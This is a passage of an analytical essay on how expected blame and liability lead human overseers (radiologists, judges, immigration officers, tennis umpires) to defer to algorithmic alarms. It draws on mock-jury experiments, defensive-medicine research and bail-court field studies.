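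If it does, their findings slightly weaken the case for deference, because they suggest that confirming an alarm is less safe than overseers may hope. Similarly, in the drunk-driver case, members of the public blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they did not blame the judge any less for agreeing with it and releasing the driver.

### Managers who set the bonus

Unlike jurors, who see an overseer once, after a disaster, managers see many decisions and can punish one that caused no harm. Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin, studied managers in a laboratory experiment. Some participants made decisions after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, and others acted as managers who set the decision-makers' bonuses. According to a press release from ResponseSource, managers could sometimes see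 all the recommendations, sometimes only one and sometimes none.

Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode the algorithm, even those whose own knowledge had led to a better decision and outcome. Decision-makers learned to follow the algorithm even when they knew better, and their decisions got worse. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* gave a similar account in January 2025. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly.

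A manager who penalises every override puts much more pressure on an overseer than a jury that penalises only misses. In the running example, a jury would have to add about 12.8 units to each of the 36 misses before the overseer would confirm every alarm. A manager could get the same result by taking 0.56 units from the overseer for each of the 820 dismissals. Both penalties total about 460 units, but the manager's comes every day and applies even when the overseer is right to dismiss the alarm.

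The accounts of the experiment don't give the size of the bonus cuts, so it isn't clear whether they would reach this level. The accounts also don't separate overrides in which someone dismissed a warning from those in which someone acted without one. If managers dislike both equally, their employees will follow the algorithm more closely whether or not it raises an alarm. This distinction matters little in many jobs, because overseers rarely want to act on a case that the AI has classified as harmless.

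Outside the laboratory, managers may have reasons to reward disagreement, since an employee who always agrees with the AI looks lazy or easy to replace with it. Experienced professionals may also override an algorithm partly to show that they have knowledge it lacks. The experiment shows that managers can punish good overrides and that people respond to the punishment. How often employers do this would have to be measured in particular workplaces.

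### The missing comparison

Testing whether blame is asymmetric requires comparing how people judge an overseer who wrongly dismissed an alarm with how they judge one who wrongly confirmed the same alarm. No experiment appears to have done this. Bernstein's jurors and the participants who judged the drunk driver's release saw only misses. Tobia and colleagues and Tacconelli and colleagues included wrongly accepted advice, but the patient suffered the same harm either way, whereas a missed bleed and a needless second scan do very different amounts of harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) was designed to compare misses with false alarms in the same setting, on the hypothesis that people would rate false alarms less negatively. However, its participants judged the AI, not a human deciding how to act on its output.

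The experiment would not be difficult to design. Participants would all read about the same head scan, which an AI had flagged but in which the radiologist saw a patch of calcium and no blood. The radiologist would either confirm the alarm or dismiss it, and the patient would either have a bleed or not, giving four endings: a miss, a false alarm acted on and two correct decisions. All participants would learn how often such flags are correct and how much harm each error did. Their reactions to the correct decisions would show whether people resent overrides in general, as the managers did, or only overrides that end badly.

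The usual 1-to-7 rating scales would be too narrow, because fair blame for a miss in the running example is nine times as great as for a false alarm. If participants gave the miss 6 and the false alarm 2, they could be showing a strong bias against misses or blaming the radiologist too much for the false alarm. Researchers would do better to ask for damages in dollars or to let participants take money from the overseer's pay. If the penalty for a miss came out at more than about 22 times the penalty for a false alarm, an overseer who cared only about penalties would confirm every alarm.

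The experimenters would also have to tell participants what evidence the radiologist had. Someone who reads only that a radiologist dismissed a correct alarm may assume that the radiologist was careless or never looked at the scan. If blame falls sharply once people learn that the radiologist examined the scan and found a plausible explanation for the alarm, then much of the blame was for seeming not to have checked, rather than for overriding the AI.

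### From short stories to courts and workplaces

Reading a one-page story is a poor substitute for sitting through a trial. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they reach a verdict. In a case like Bernstein's, one side's expert would probably explain how often the AI is wrong, which might shrink the AI penalty. The opposing expert could describe how many bleeds the AI had caught that doctors missed, which might increase it. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice suits settle, but their results still matter for those cases because the sum each side will accept depends on what it expects a jury to do.

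The participants are also a selected group. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited 2,291 US adults but analysed only the 1,202 who finished and passed attention checks. Courts cannot remove inattentive jurors as easily. Tobia and colleagues found that their own results held when they included everyone, which is reassuring about the direction of the effect.

Ratings may not predict how people punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, yet punished the two about equally. This gap doesn't seem to come from participants who took the task less seriously, since those who never punished anyone gave much the same ratings as those who did. A half-point difference in how reasonable a doctor seems might similarly have no effect on damages. Even though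 the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, average ratings were above the middle of the scale, towards reasonable, in every group except the Americans in 2020 who read about a doctor rejecting standard advice.

All of these stories also begin after someone has been harmed and has complained, so they leave out how seldom people sue over false alarms. That may matter far more than jurors' attitudes. Suppose jurors are perfectly fair and award nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, but one in 20 patients with a missed bleed sues, compared with one in 2,000 of those who had needless tests. (These rates are invented.) A miss then costs the radiologist 900 times as much as a false alarm on average, and the decision threshold falls to about 0.1%. If liability were their only concern, even an overseer who was right 95% of the time would confirm every alarm, despite the jurors having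 no bias.

Overseers may not know these probabilities either, and they act on the blame they expect. A radiologist who has heard that nearly three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient after an AI's correct flag might become afraid to dismiss any flag. But that figure applies only to cases in which the flag was correct and the patient's claim reached a jury. In the running example, a radiologist who dismisses an alarm after a clear reading has a 95.6% chance of being right, in which case there is no missed bleed for a patient to sue over.

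## What defensive medicine shows about fear of blame

The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model matters only if professionals change their decisions when they expect blame. Economists have studied this in medicine for decades, because the rules on suing doctors differ between places and change over time. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to protect against legal claims. It includes ordering tests the doctor thinks are unnecessary, called assurance behaviour, and refusing risky patients or procedures, called avoidance. An overseer who confirms an alarm they believe is false is doing something much like assurance behaviour.

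### Which errors lead to claims

Patients seldom sue over a needless scan, but a missed diagnosis can do enough harm to make a lawsuit worthwhile. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) lists missed diagnoses and delayed treatment, but not unnecessary tests, among the most common causes of malpractice claims in emergency care. When the researchers asked 128 Turkish emergency specialists which patients were most likely to sue, about 71% named patients with vague or undiagnosed complaints and 63% named patients who came back soon after going home, both groups in which the doctor may have missed something.

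Extra care also seems to protect doctors from malpractice claims. The review *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* cites a study of hospital inpatients in which doctors who spent an average of $39,379 per stay had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent $19,725. The high spenders may have differed in other ways, such as how much time they spent with patients, so the extra spending may not explain the whole gap. But a doctor who saw these figures could reasonably conclude that doing more reduces the risk of a claim.

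Good judgement protects doctors less reliably than it should under the negligence rule. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, reports US research published in the early 1990s, which found that only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and that five-sixths of the malpractice cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. Even a careful doctor therefore has some reason to fear a lawsuit.

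### What doctors say they do

Most doctors say they practise defensively. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues that puts the share at 75.8% of physicians worldwide (95% confidence interval 72.3% to 79.3%). In Yılmaz Başer and colleagues' own survey, 77% of the Turkish specialists had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of a possible lawsuit. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% of respondents ordered imaging and 66% consulted other doctors solely for defensive purposes.

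The fear extends well beyond doctors who have been involved in a malpractice suit. Only 16% of the Turkish specialists had been, but 78% had a colleague who had, and 84% felt at least some anxiety about malpractice suits. More anxious specialists reported more assurance behaviour, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation with avoidance was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The survey's response rate is unknown, and the doctors who worry most about lawsuits may have been the most willing to answer.

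These percentages show how many doctors say they practise defensively, but not how often they do it. A doctor who orders one defensive scan a year can give the same answer as one who orders a defensive scan every morning. The review of defensive medicine gives an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of inpatient services is purely defensive and another 10.1% is partly defensive. Three-quarters of doctors could easily practise defensively even if defensive care is a small part of what they do.

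### What doctors do when the law changes

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared US states that made it harder to win large sums from doctors with states that did not. They used records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, whom hospitals had treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They added up each patient's hospital spending over the following year, then compared how spending had changed in the two groups of states. This comparison removes national trends and any permanent differences between states.

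Reforms that limited liability directly, for example by capping damages, reduced spending by 5 to 9%, while those that limited it only indirectly had no substantial effect. Neither kind made a meaningful difference to deaths or serious complications. According to Kessler, the extra treatment caused by liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year.

The reforms had a larger effect on patients with ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, than on patients who had just had a heart attack. Kessler suggests that the less severe illness leaves more room for doubt about whether intensive treatment is worthwhile. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's prediction that a penalty changes doubtful decisions first. In a later paper, *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (2002), Kessler and McClellan found that malpractice pressure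 affects diagnostic decisions more than treatment decisions.

Doctors can still be sued in states that cap damages, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied doctors whom some patients could not sue at all. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment in a military hospital but can sue over treatment in a civilian one. Their dependents can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber measured how much less care active-duty patients received on base than off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could always sue, because military hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian ones. As a further check, they used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue.

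Both methods gave about the same answer. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarises the working paper, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, though they don't regard this as conclusive. They also warn that military doctors are more likely to be salaried and that active-duty patients are healthier than the general population.

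The health results bear on whether blame is asymmetric or merely strong. If the threat of a lawsuit made careless doctors take proper care, patients who could not sue should have done worse. In both studies they did about as well, so much of the extra care probably brought little benefit. This is consistent with liability having pushed doctors' decision thresholds too low. The extra tests may still have caught a few serious illnesses, but too few to show up in the death rate.

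Other research found almost no effect. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the standard for suing over emergency care from ordinary to gross negligence. Patients then had to prove that the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely (RAND, *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice*, 2014). *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared these states with their neighbours, using 3.8 million Medicare records from 1997 to 2011. Emergency doctors in the reform states did not order fewer CT or MRI scans or admit fewer patients. Charges fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

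I can't be certain from these studies why near-immunity did so little in emergency departments when immunity did more in military hospitals.

One possible reason is that the military rule is older and simpler. A doctor on a base knows that an active-duty patient cannot sue, whereas a doctor in Texas had to trust that a new legal standard would hold up. Emergency doctors also know little about their patients and have a scanner nearby. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* describes the wider research as mixed, with results that depend on how researchers measure the risk of a claim.

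Fear of blame can also make doctors do less. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* found that surgeons were less likely to operate on torn shoulder tendons in states where the law put more pressure on them. Liability rules were associated with differences of 1 to 9 percentage points in surgery rates. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, which used the same military rules as Frakes and Gruber's study of inpatients, found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans when mothers could not sue. An operation can injure a patient in ways that a scan seldom does, so a surgeon may expect more blame for operating than for waiting. If so, fear of blame would push an overseer to confirm an alarm that calls for a scan but might push them to dismiss one that calls for surgery.

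### Why the surveys and the behaviour differ

Doctors usually have several reasons for ordering a test. The patient wants it, the result might be useful, and, as Kessler points out, health insurance pays for most of it. A doctor may sincerely name fear of a lawsuit as the main reason and still order the test after the fear has gone, because the other reasons remain. Waxman explained the emergency department results by saying that "the path of least resistance still may favor resource-intensive care".

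Defensive habits can also become normal practice. According to the neurosurgeons' survey, doctors once relied on a patient's history and a physical examination to decide who needed imaging for back pain. Now many order an MRI scan to protect themselves, and the scan is becoming part of the initial examination. Once most doctors order it, a doctor who doesn't will look careless regardless of the law, so a change in the law might take many years to reverse the habit.

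Lawsuits also hurt doctors in ways that a cap on damages does not prevent. Malpractice insurance covers most of the financial cost, so an American doctor who is sued mainly loses time and emotional energy. Under Kessler and McClellan's model, cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment for elderly heart patients by about 6%, roughly as much as the direct reforms did. Even a doctor who cannot be sued may feel guilty about a death or lose the respect of colleagues. The legal studies therefore measure the effect of removing one source of blame, which is probably smaller than the effect of blame as a whole.

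The surveys reflect more than complaints about lawyers, though. Kessler describes a survey in which doctors in states that had reformed their laws reported a relative fall in the effect of malpractice pressure on their work. Doctors who had recently faced a claim were more likely to say that they had changed how they practised. Insurance Journal's *Tougher State Malpractice Laws May Not Reduce Defensive Medicine* (2014) mentions research from 2013 in which doctors who worried more about malpractice ordered more diagnostic tests for their patients. Worried doctors may be cautious people who would order more tests anyway, but their stated fear does match their behaviour.

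### What clinicians expect from AI alerts

The family doctor who worried about dismissing a suicide flag was one of 42 physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. Half were psychiatrists and half family doctors, all from one health system in the American Midwest. The interviews took place in early 2022 and were about hypothetical tools, so they record what doctors expected, not how they responded to real alerts.

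A psychiatrist in the same study said that if a psychiatrist relies on an AI system and the patient dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Both doctors were imagining a missed danger, the other doctor after overruling a correct warning and the psychiatrist after relying on the machine. Neither imagined a lawsuit from a patient over an unnecessary intervention.

Another family doctor objected that a suicide flag is no use unless the doctor can do something about it, such as send the patient to a counsellor. Without that option, the doctor cannot escape blame by confirming the alarm, because the flag leaves a record that someone knew about the danger and the doctor has no good way to act on it. One family doctor, however, described quickly clicking through existing warnings "to get them out of my face".

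No case law in England has yet clarified how AI advice affects the standard of care, according to AI guidance that NHS Resolution updated in September 2026. NHS Resolution, which runs the indemnity schemes for the National Health Service, expects patients to bring claims against the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than against the AI's developer. It also tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision.

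The guidance lists questions that could arise in a dispute, including whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgement, and whether anyone disregarded the system's known limitations. A radiologist who confirmed every alarm without reading the scan would struggle to defend themselves on both points. English guidance therefore puts some legal pressure on overseers to think for themselves. But for a bleed detector, most claims would still arise from missed bleeds.

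NHS schemes cover negligence claims, so money is a smaller worry for NHS doctors than for those in private practice, who have to arrange their own cover. Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for harm from a defective AI system, because English law does not clearly treat such systems as products. Medical Protection supports doctors who face claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers. The change it wants would help a doctor who followed bad advice but not one who dismissed a correct alarm, since the AI in that case had no defect. It could therefore make following the AI even safer relative to overruling it.

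### The missing measurement

No study published since 2025 appears to have isolated the effect of liability concern on how doctors respond to AI alerts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on clinicians who use AI, with searches up to August 2026. The review examines four ways reliance on AI might harm diagnosis, none of which is fear of liability: automation bias, loss of skill, undetected model failures, and unequal performance across patient groups.

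In some of the review's experiments, doctors followed incorrect AI suggestions and their accuracy fell sharply. Even physicians trained in AI literacy were misled. No patient can sue over a simulated case, so errors in those cases probably come from trust or poor checking. Doctors can therefore defer to AI even when they have no lawsuit to fear, but these experiments don't measure how much more they would defer if they could be sued.

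Military hospitals could provide the missing comparison. Suppose a base hospital installs a bleed detector, and the same radiologists read scans from active-duty patients, who cannot sue, and from dependents, who can. If fear of liability causes deference, the radiologists should dismiss more of the false alarms about active-duty patients. The two groups also differ in age and health, so researchers would need the same figures from civilian hospitals, where both groups can sue. They could then subtract the difference found there, as Frakes and Gruber did.

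### From extra tests to AI alarms

Without an AI alarm, a doctor has to think of a danger before ordering a defensive scan. An alarm identifies the danger and leaves a record that the doctor knew of it. If a patient sues over a missed bleed and there was no alarm, the patient's lawyer must show that a careful doctor would have suspected the bleed, whereas with an alarm on file the lawyer can start by asking why the doctor ignored it. The alarm also helps the doctor justify an unnecessary scan to an insurer or colleague. It therefore raises the expected blame for a missed bleed and lowers the expected blame for an unnecessary scan, and both changes lower the doctor's threshold for ordering a scan.

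When the AI finds nothing, the effect may reverse. A doctor who would have ordered a scan just in case can now point to the AI's negative result, and mock jurors were somewhat more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed. AI could therefore reduce defensive testing among the 8,840 unflagged cases in the running example while increasing it among the 1,160 flagged ones. Whether total testing would rise or fall is unknown.

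Kessler argues that defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if insurance didn't shield doctors and patients from the price of care. The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to alarms that lead to a cheap test paid for by someone else. It is less relevant to bail decisions, where confirming an alarm puts a person in jail.

The military study can still give a rough idea of how strong the pressure is. If patients who cannot sue receive 22% fewer tests, the right to sue increases testing by about 28%. In the running example, an overseer with graded impressions and no extra penalty acts on 445 alarms. A 28% increase would bring that to about 570, which corresponds in the model to a penalty of about 6.5 units. The overseer would still dismiss about 590 alarms, and the real loss would rise only from 494 units to about 521.

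An alarm on file might raise the penalty further. If it increases the legal risk by a factor of 1.3, as the mock-jury verdicts suggest, the penalty becomes about 8.4 units and the overseer still dismisses around 560 alarms. If readings can only be "threat" or "clear", this penalty would make an overseer who is right 70% of the time confirm every alarm, but not one who is right 80% of the time.

These figures are based on the assumptions that doctors respond to alarms as they do to decisions about ordering tests, and that without liability they would weigh the two errors correctly. The figures also leave out guilt, reputation and pressure from managers, which would add to the penalty. If the results from emergency departments in Texas, Georgia and South Carolina are the better guide, the legal part of the penalty may be close to zero.

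## Field evidence from judges, immigration officers and tennis umpires

In studies of defensive medicine, the blame a doctor faces varies, but no machine advises the doctor. Economists have also studied people in bail courts, immigration detention and professional tennis whom an algorithm advises or whose decisions it reviews. In these settings, it is hard to tell whether a recommendation changed a decision because of the information it carried or because of the blame the overseer expected.

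### A recommendation without new information

Kentucky judges already had risk assessments when the state legislature added recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this sequence to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the risk assessments.

After an arrest, a court officer scored the defendant on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and described the case, giving the risk level but not the points. Within a few minutes, the judge either let the defendant go home without paying or set money bail, which keeps anyone who can't pay in jail.

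On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended against money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". This was a large change, because about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of cases. A cut-off matching their existing habits would have been 4 points instead of 14.

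A judge who knows the risk level can learn nothing more from this recommendation, so it should have had no effect if recommendations matter only as information, but if they also affect blame, judges should have waived money bail more often. In *Who decides*, McKay (2025) quotes Albright's explanation that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

### How Albright measured the effect

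Judges might have become more lenient in 2011 for reasons unrelated to the recommendation, such as crowded jails, but those reasons should have affected high-risk defendants too. Albright therefore subtracted the change in waivers for high-risk defendants from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a method called differences-in-differences. In about 131,000 first bail decisions, the waiver rate rose by 15 percentage points more for the low- and moderate-risk group than for the high-risk group. That is an increase of about half over the low- and moderate-risk group's starting rate of 31%.

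The two groups are very different, though, and might not have followed the same trend without the law. Albright's second method compares defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who are almost equally risky. After the law, judges waived bail 12.7 percentage points more often for those just below it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants, and those just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method economists call differences-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges waived bail for 16% of defendants just above the cut-off, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

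Another correction was necessary because the law did give new information to judges who had ignored the risk level. Officers and judges could previously leave it out of the phone call, but the law required them to discuss it.

Albright estimated how often judges had heard the risk label before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The "low" label raised waivers by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges had heard it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9) before the law. So a fifth of the label's effect at the higher cut-off was also new, and Albright had to subtract it from the 6.2 points. The label's full effect there was at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), which makes the correction at most 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore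 raised waivers by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%.

The lower figure is uncertain because the 80% estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points could easily be due to chance. If judges had heard the risk level in only 60% of cases, the same arithmetic would give a lower bound of 1.9 points, and at 50% it would give zero.

Albright's other check avoids this problem by looking at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero on the checklist. Any judge could see that they were low risk without hearing the label. Waivers for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, and new information seems unlikely to explain the rise.

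### Cover for leniency

Kentucky's recommendation is the mirror image of an alarm. An alarm exposes an overseer who dismisses it to extra blame, whereas a recommendation to release protects a judge who releases someone. Both change the decision threshold. Suppose a judge in the running example, with no recommendation on file, expects 9 units of blame for a miss on top of the 9 units of real harm:

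| Recommendation on file | Blame beyond the real harm of a miss | Probability of a threat above which the judge detains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 0 | 10% |
| None | 9 | 5.3% |
| Detain | 18 | 3.6% |

If a defendant has a 7% chance of being a threat, the judge releases them only when the recommendation is to release. If the chance is 4.4%, the judge releases them unless the recommendation is to detain.

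Kentucky provides evidence about the effect of a recommendation to release (the move from the middle row to the top one). Deference to alarms is the move from the middle row to the bottom one. The two effects may differ in size, because a recommendation to release can only remove blame that the judge already expected, while an alarm might add any amount.

Albright offers anecdotes about the effect of alarms. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. A school therapist, imagining a tool that labels someone high risk, asked whether you are "just going to let them go".

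Albright infers that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, but the court data don't measure how much blame any judge expected, and other explanations fit the same data. Some judges may have followed the legislature's recommendation out of respect for the law. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, since in McLaughlin and Spiess's model even a small fixed burden on overriding can change decisions. The recommendation may also have become the default answer in phone calls that last only a few minutes.

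The judges remained fairly independent even with the recommendation, setting money bail in more than half of the cases in which the law advised against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, although following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. Waivers rose much more than releases, presumably because many of the defendants whose bail was waived would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

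### Judges before an election

A judge facing re-election has more to lose from a miss just before the vote than just after it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used this difference in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* to study judges who received real alarms in the form of recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues examined 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced competitive partisan re-election contests in 2017. The study followed these judges and the others quarter by quarter. The two groups had almost identical cases. Defendants in both groups had about ten prior arrests on average, and 43% faced a felony charge. The algorithm recommended detention for 20% of defendants, but 67% of those defendants got out before trial.

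Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly after the election, their decisions returned to normal. A temporary rise in the blame they expected for a miss explains this pattern better than automation bias does, because judges are unlikely to have gained trust in the algorithm for a few months and then lost it after the election.

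It is less clear that the alarm itself mattered. Elections seem to make judges harsher in general. Prison Legal News' *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections* describes research on 22,095 sentences from the 1990s, in which judges added 12 to 16 months just before re-election. Releasing high-risk defendants would also look worst in a campaign, whether or not an algorithm had flagged them. To isolate the alarm's effect, researchers could compare defendants just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off before an election, as Albright did in Kentucky.

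The extra detentions had little effect on missed court dates and new arrests. This may be surprising, because Angelova and colleagues found in their earlier bail study that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

However, any benefit would have been hard to detect. Suppose the judges on the ballot detained an extra 10 of every 100 flagged defendants. Only a fifth of defendants are flagged, so this would add 2 detentions per 100 defendants overall. In the earlier study, 29% of defendants whom judges released against a recommendation missed court or were arrested again. At that rate, the extra detentions would lower misconduct by about 0.6 percentage points, far too little to notice among the roughly 900 cases these judges heard each quarter. The finding therefore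 doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient in normal times or too harsh before the vote.

### Immigration officers whose tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to help decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases are pending. The software assesses how likely each person is to flee or to endanger the public. It could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release.

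*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. When they overrode it to release someone, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

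ICE officers respond to alarms differently from bail judges. According to Hausman, before the software stopped making release recommendations, officers rejected well over half of them, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. In the earlier study by Angelova and colleagues, judges rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Hausman suggests that officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

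Having to justify a release in writing may add to the pressure. HSToday describes an audit in which ICE had released only 3% of the people the software recommended detaining. The auditors found that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 71% of the sampled releases.

Still, the drop in releases is weaker evidence about recommendations than the Kentucky result. The 5 June update also changed how the software scored flight risk, and it cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman can't tell how much of the drop came from the new scores and how much from the new recommendations. Officers may also have taken the missing option as a sign of what their managers wanted, in which case they were following an order delivered through the software.

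The officers' decisions had started to change before the software did, and in the same direction. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined ICE records from the New York City area. In February 2017, after a new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, officials overrode about 15% of the software's recommendations for people who posed a low risk to public safety. By May they overrode almost 40%. The February policy can't by itself explain the sudden drop in June.

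After the update, the override rate in New York fell quickly because the software had stopped recommending release, so officers had less to disagree with. Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged the software partly by how often officers overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to match the officers' preferences. Fitting software to its overseers' preferences can therefore produce a low override rate even when the overseers don't defer to it.

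### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

In tennis, the human decides first and the machine checks the decision, which reverses the usual order. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, settled whether the ball had landed in or out. Umpires see nothing from Hawk-Eye before making a call, so if they call balls differently once they know it can overrule them, the change can't come from advice about the ball they are judging.

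Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared 109 matches from before the challenge system with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had already been tracking the ball for television in the earlier matches, so the researchers could tell which of the umpires' calls had been wrong. For every 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of a line, umpires made these errors, counted before any correction:

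| Umpire's error | Before review | After review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called "in" when the ball was out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Called "out" when the ball was in | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Total errors fell by about 8% after adjusting for differences between matches, though a November 2026 revision of the paper notes that a decline of this size could be due to chance. The shift between the two kinds of error is clearer. When a ball landed less than 2 centimetres outside the line, umpires wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time before review was introduced and about 34% afterwards.

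A wrong "out" call is more embarrassing to have overruled than a wrong "in" call, which lets play continue. The "out" call stops play, and the rally can't be resumed. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) explains that the umpire then has to choose between replaying the point and awarding it to the challenger, in front of a crowd that has just watched the mistake on a large screen.

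The February 2025 version of the paper used a model in which umpires balance the effort of watching closely against the discomfort of being wrong and being overruled. It estimated that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls after review was introduced. They had no formal reason to, since the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires at the time, and a leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

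If an overseer in the running example came to care 37% more about misses, a miss would feel like 12.3 units instead of 9, which amounts to a penalty of 3.3. That is just below the 3.7 units at which an overseer who is right 70% of the time confirms every alarm. The mock-jury verdicts implied a penalty of 2.7 units, so the two together would be enough to make that overseer defer, but not one who is right 80% of the time. (Tennis is a long way from a hospital, so this gives only a rough sense of scale.)

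Umpires may also have learned from being corrected. Before review was introduced, they wrongly called balls "out" much more often than "in", and afterwards the two errors were almost equally common. An umpire who felt no embarrassment but noticed from the replays that they were calling too many balls out would have changed in the same direction.

Umpires' reactions within a match give some support to embarrassment as an explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires leaned away from that kind of error on later close balls. Each overturned "out" call moved them about 9 percentage points further than each overturned "in" call. An umpire who was only learning where the line is would have less reason to react so unevenly. But players choose which calls to challenge, so the corrections aren't a random sample of errors. Almog and colleagues also say they can't separate embarrassment from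 learning or from pressure by supervisors.

### Separating blame from the alarm

The Kentucky case provides the best evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but the recommendation there was to release. The election study involves real alarms and a change in blame, but every judge had the algorithm throughout, so it can't show how much of the extra detention depended on the alarm. Tennis umpires have no advice to follow or reject. The ICE update changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of any one of them.

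None of the four studies recorded what the decision-makers believed about each case before they acted. If a judge detained a flagged defendant just before an election, the studies can't show whether the judge was deferring or had really become more worried.

Researchers could combine the strengths of the Kentucky and election studies in a state where judges already see risk scores, if the state then began recommending detention for defendants who score above a cut-off. They would compare defendants just above and just below the cut-off, before and after the change, and do so separately for judges about to face re-election and for other judges. If judges follow the recommendation out of respect for the law or to avoid the effort of giving a reason for departing from it, detention should increase by about the same amount in both groups. If they follow it to avoid blame, the increase should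 be larger among judges facing re-election and should shrink after the election.

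## Liability for missed threats at banks and AI companies

US regulators fine banks that fail to report money laundering, but not banks that report innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) showed that heavy fines of this kind can produce more reports but fewer prosecutions. An AI company that looks for violent plans in its users' conversations faces a similar imbalance. The public will blame it for a killing it could have warned the police about, but will rarely hear about the harmless users it reported. OpenAI faced this kind of blame in 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada.

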